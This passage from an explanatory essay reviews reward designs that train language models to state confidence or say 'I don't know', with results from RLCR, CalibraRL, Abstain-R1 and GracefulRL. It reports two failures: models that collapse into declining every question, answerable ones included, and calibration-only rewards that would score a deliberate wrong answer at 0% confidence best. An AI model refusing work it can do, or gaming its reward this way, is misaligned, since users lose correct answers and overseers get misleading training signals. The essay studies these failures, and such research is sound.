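$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is therefore highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the best answer is the one most likely to be right. Suppose again that a composer's birthplace is Vienna with 60% probability and Prague with 30%. Answering Vienna with 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, Vienna with 100% confidence earns 0.20, and Prague with 30% confidence earns 0.09. An answer with no chance of being right, given with 0% confidence, earns nothing.

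That last option would score best if the reward covered calibration alone. Without the point for correctness, Vienna at 60% confidence loses 0.24 on average, while a deliberate error at 0% confidence loses nothing. Damani and colleagues warn that this could happen, especially with larger models, under *Rewarding Doubt*, a 2025 method by Stangel and colleagues that rewards only calibration, using a capped logarithmic score. They don't report that it did. Adding a point for correctness would not fix the problem if the logarithmic score were uncapped. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would then average −0.19, still less than a deliberate error at 0% confidence.

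RLCR gives a model little reward for improving on hard questions, which it usually gets wrong. If the model raises its chance of being right from 5% to 10%, its average outcome reward rises by 0.05, but its average RLCR reward rises by only 0.0075.

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to doubt its answer. They then tested it on six other datasets, ranging from trivia to graduate-level science.

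| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | Other sets: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Outcome reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Outcome reward, confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training on the outcome reward, the model's ECE equals its error rate, as expected if it claimed nearly 100% confidence in every answer. On HotpotQA, RLCR closed almost the whole gap between confidence and accuracy but lost about one point of accuracy. On the other datasets, it halved the base model's ECE, but confidence and accuracy still differed by 21 points on average. Even the HotpotQA result is weaker than it looks, because RLCR's Brier score there is 0.21, and giving every answer 62% confidence would score about 0.24 (lower is better). The model had learned its average accuracy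 very well but was only moderately good at identifying which answers were wrong.

A model trained on mathematics showed a similar pattern. Its accuracy on mathematics was 72.7%, compared with 72.9% with the outcome reward, and its ECE was 0.10 instead of 0.26. On other subjects, its accuracy was 1.6 points lower and its ECE was about half as large. Tuning the model first on examples of reasoning about uncertainty improved calibration further, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%.

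Most of the gain in calibration comes from the reward rather than from asking the model to reflect. On HotpotQA, prompting the outcome-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis, an instruction that more than halved the length of its responses.

RLCR lets users choose between coverage and error after the model is trained. A user who ignores every answer below 80% confidence still loses some right ones, but can use the same model with an 80% threshold for medicine and a 30% threshold for a quiz.

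### Adapting the reward to the question

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps "I don't know" as a response but sets its reward separately for each question, using the other responses in the group. Declining scores about 0.39 if the group contains one right answer and four wrong ones, and about −0.39 if it contains four right and one wrong. An answer scores 1 if right or −1 if wrong, minus half the squared gap between the model's average token probability and the outcome, so a confident error scores lower than a hesitant one.

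The researchers trained two models on questions that each came with five Wikipedia passages. The table shows results as percentages right / wrong / declined. Each figure is an average over three question sets, calculated from the researchers' scores.

| Training | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 / 31 / 36 | 39 / 35 / 25 |
| Outcome reward | 54 / 46 / 0 | 55 / 45 / 0 |
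| TruthRL's reward | 42 / 20 / 37 | 38 / 23 / 39 |
| CalibraRL | 36 / 14 / 50 | 40 / 19 / 41 |

Compared with TruthRL's reward, CalibraRL mostly made Llama more cautious: the model gave six fewer wrong answers but also six fewer right ones. It improved Qwen, which gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. After training on TriviaQA alone, Llama gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones on HotpotQA, so the benefit depends on the kind of training questions.

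CalibraRL also cut the ECE by 31% on average, though Qwen's ECE on HotpotQA only fell from 0.51 to 0.34. Zhang and colleagues calculate the ECE only over the questions a model answers, so it would fall if the model declined the questions on which it had been overconfident, even if its confidence stayed the same.

*Abstain-R1* uses rewards to teach a different skill, noticing that a question lacks the information needed to answer it. Its reinforcement learning stage uses the unanswerable mathematics problems of Song, Shi and Zhao. Declining to answer one of these earns 0.3 points, and correctly saying what is missing earns another 0.7. On answerable questions, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and declining loses 1. Even a wrong answer to an answerable question therefore scores higher than declining, so this reward can't teach a model to decline because its memory is unreliable.

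Abstain-R1, a version of Qwen2.5 3B Instruct trained with a reward that penalises wrong answers, declined 68% of the unanswerable test questions, up from 9% before training, and correctly named the problem in 55%. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, but a version trained without any unanswerable questions reached 67.5%. That version declined almost none of the answerable questions, while Abstain-R1 declined a fifth of them.

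### When a model learns to decline everything

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (January 2026) reported in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* that small models can react sharply to the reward for declining. They trained two models with GRPO on questions from medical entrance exams, adding "I don't know" as a fifth option. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. Each of the last two columns shows the percentages right / wrong / declined.

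| Reward for declining | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but sampling error does not explain Granite's lack of answers in the bottom row. A model that followed the rule perfectly would still answer the questions it was at least 65% sure of. Granite got 47% of the questions right before training, so answering every question scores worse than declining them all once the threshold passes 0.47, and Granite stopped answering most questions above that point. Qwen3 started at 67.5%, above all four thresholds, and kept answering.

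The opposite failure occurred on open-ended mathematics problems. Before training, Granite almost never answered "I don't know" to these, so reinforcement learning had almost no such answers to reward, and the trained model never declined. Jha and colleagues then tried tuning Granite before reinforcement learning, on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". The final model was right on 35% of problems and wrong on 26%, about half the untrained model's error rate. Reinforcement learning alone had reached 66% right and 34% wrong, so the added tuning led to 8 fewer errors but 31 fewer right answers per 100 problems.

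Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found the same collapse in a maze. A small network could try to reach a distant goal for 1 point or walk to a nearby safe square for 0.4. It soon went to the safe square every time, whether it was trained with GRPO or with RLOO, a related method that does not divide by the standard deviation. Under RLOO, the network stopped using the safe square when it was worth only 0.1, and only a narrow range of rewards between 0.1 and 0.4 gave useful behaviour. Qwen3 1.7B, trained with RLOO and a reward of 0.4 for "I don't know", ended up declining every mathematics problem in its training set.

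### Why the collapse is hard to reverse

GRPO provides no training signal on a question if the model declines to answer in every sampled response, because the rewards are then equal. If a model answers only once in 1,000 tries, fewer than 1% of groups of eight responses will contain an answer.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, a paper from August 2026, show that the problem goes beyond GRPO. Let the model answer with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $v$ is an internal score that training can adjust. With no reward for declining, the average reward changes with $v$ at the rate

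$$\sigma(v)\,\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\,\big[(1+\lambda)p - \lambda\big]$$

The bracket is the average reward for answering. The factor in front is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in 1,000. Training therefore barely changes a model that almost never answers, however much it would gain by answering. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model contains the same factor, so it can't pull the model back either.

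This explains why a model keeps abstaining, but not why it starts to abstain on questions it can answer. In Che and colleagues' simulations, the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and 20% on the rest, and a wrong answer loses 4.5 points. On average, answering gains 0.45 points on an easy question and loses 3.4 on a hard one. If the model can't yet tell the two kinds apart well, the quickest way to stop the losses is to answer fewer questions of both kinds. The average reward then rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

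Developers often discard groups with identical rewards and sample new ones. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't help, because the reward's expected effect on the model per sampled response stays the same. They also found that GRPO can cancel out the size of the penalty. When a group of eight responses contains one answer and seven abstentions, the answer's advantage is 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. Training then favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, even if the penalty was meant to set that threshold at 82%.

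To test the theory, researchers trained Qwen2.5 1.5B with RLOO on a mixture of easy and hard trivia. On 500 held-out easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and recovered after more than 6,000, but they ran that experiment only once.

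They had built the mixture so that answering everything would lose points, a condition their theory requires for a collapse. They suggest that TruthRL avoided one because its penalty was only 1 and retrieved documents may have kept accuracy high enough that answering everything would not lose points. This may not fully explain the result. Without documents, Llama was right on at most 43% of CRAG questions under any method tested, so answering everything would have lost points, yet the TruthRL model still answered 55% of them. The theory allows this if a model can separately adjust how readily it answers each question.

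The condition still applies to stronger models if the penalty is large. Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly, and it declines or gives a partly correct answer on at most another 10%. If it answered every question, it would gain points at a penalty of 1 but lose points at a penalty of 4.

### Two repairs

Che and colleagues remove "I don't know" from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the developer applies a threshold only when the model is in use. Every response's score depends on whether it is right, so the learning signal can't vanish in the same way. The reward resembles RLCR's but gives 2 points for a correct answer. When the reported confidence is accurate, the average reward is $p + p^2$ plus a constant, which restores the incentive to improve on hard questions.

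With this reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered about 80% of the questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers estimated the model's confidence from its internal activity, using a small added layer. They didn't test whether confidence stated in words would work as well.

Arora and colleagues keep "I don't know" and change what training maximises. If a right answer earns 1, declining earns $c$ and an error earns 0, their method, GracefulRL, maximises

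$$(1-c)\log P(\text{right}) + c\,\log\big(1 - P(\text{wrong})\big)$$

for each question. As the chance of a right answer approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so a model that declines everything gets a strong push to try again whenever a right answer turns up among its samples. The method pays for this with some extra guessing. Under the ordinary reward, the best policy never answers when $p$ is below $c$. Under this one, the best policy answers with a probability of $(1-c)/(1-p)$. With $c = 0.8$ and $p = 0.4$, it still guesses a third of the time.

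Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on mathematics with five levels of $c$ at once, each tied to a phrase in the prompt, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious phrase cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, so the model must have declined at least 73% of the problems. The model also gave more right answers than RLCR with a confidence cut-off at the same error rate. But the RLCR in that comparison gave only 1 point for correctness, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two repairs is better.

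The model's caution carried over to AbstentionBench, which covers many subjects besides mathematics. The F1 score on this benchmark is high when a model declines most of the questions it should and few others. The model scored 0.68 with the most cautious phrase, while the developer's instruction-tuned version of a similar model scored 0.59.

In the game Minesweeper, rewarding caution did not reduce wins. When Arora and colleagues gave half a point for ending a game without hitting a mine, Qwen3 4B won 77.4% of games, compared with 67.4% without that reward, and hit a mine in 6.0%, compared with 17.0%. They suggest that playing safe early leaves the model able to win later. A question that takes a single answer does not give the model that later opportunity.

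### How many right answers the models keep

Several of these papers report that their training preserves accuracy. This is often true relative to the model before training, because reinforcement learning also improves the answers. The stricter comparison is with a model trained the same way but rewarded only for accuracy. The last column again gives the penalty per error at which the two versions score equally.

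| Method, model and test | Right | Wrong | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL, Llama 3.1 8B, CRAG | 60% → 57% | 40% → 19% | 0.18 |
| TruthRL, Llama 3.1 8B, three other sets | 50% → 40% | 50% → 19% | 0.29 |
| CalibraRL, Llama 3 8B, three sets | 54% → 36% | 46% → 14% | 0.56 |
| CalibraRL, Qwen2.5 7B, three sets | 55% → 40% | 45% → 19% | 0.60 |
| GracefulRL, Qwen3 4B, AIME | 3.1 points lower | 79% → 9% | 0.04 |

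The cautious version is better for anyone who thinks an error does at least 60% as much harm as a right answer does good. The figure for AIME is so low because the model was nearly always wrong there, so it had many errors to avoid and few right answers to lose. R-Tuning's break-even penalties ran from 0.37 to 1.02, so rewards that penalise wrong answers seem to avoid more errors per right answer lost than refusal examples do, although the models and questions differ.

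### Requests without an answer key

All of these rewards require a way to check whether an answer is correct. The training questions have short reference answers, or a game or program determines the result. Zhang and colleagues leave long answers to future work, *Abstain-R1* calls transfer to open-ended settings unclear, and Che and colleagues limit their claims to answers that a program can grade.

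In principle, the rule extends to long answers. If each true claim earns a point and each false one loses $\lambda$, a model should include a claim only when its chance of being true exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Kang and colleagues' results on biographies show that a similar reward can remove false claims and keep the true ones. But such a reward also gives points for safe, empty claims, and it needs a reliable way to check facts.

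A judge that misses errors lowers the confidence threshold above which answering scores better than abstaining. Suppose an error should lose 1 point, but the judge misses 40% of errors and gives those a full point. Answering then scores better on average whenever the chance of being right exceeds 17%, although the designer intended 50%. Wen and colleagues' evaluators missed about 40% of errors on the reading task before RLHF. If training also makes errors harder to spot, the threshold falls further. For a request such as career advice, there may be no fact to check, and the reward then depends on what raters like.

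### Research models and products

Most of the TruthRL researchers worked at Meta, but the models they describe are experimental versions of Llama and Qwen, not a Meta product. The other studies come from academic groups and also use open models, none with more than 8 billion parameters. Released models that often decline to answer, such as gpt-5-thinking-mini, may have been trained with a similar reward. But refusal examples or preference data could produce the same behaviour, and test scores can't show which method a company used. Anthropic evaluates Claude Opus 4.6 with a net score, but this doesn't reveal how the company trained it.

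A commercial model also goes through other training, either alongside training with such a reward or after it. These experiments end when the abstention training ends, so they don't show whether the caution would last through a later round of RLHF with raters who mark down hedged answers.
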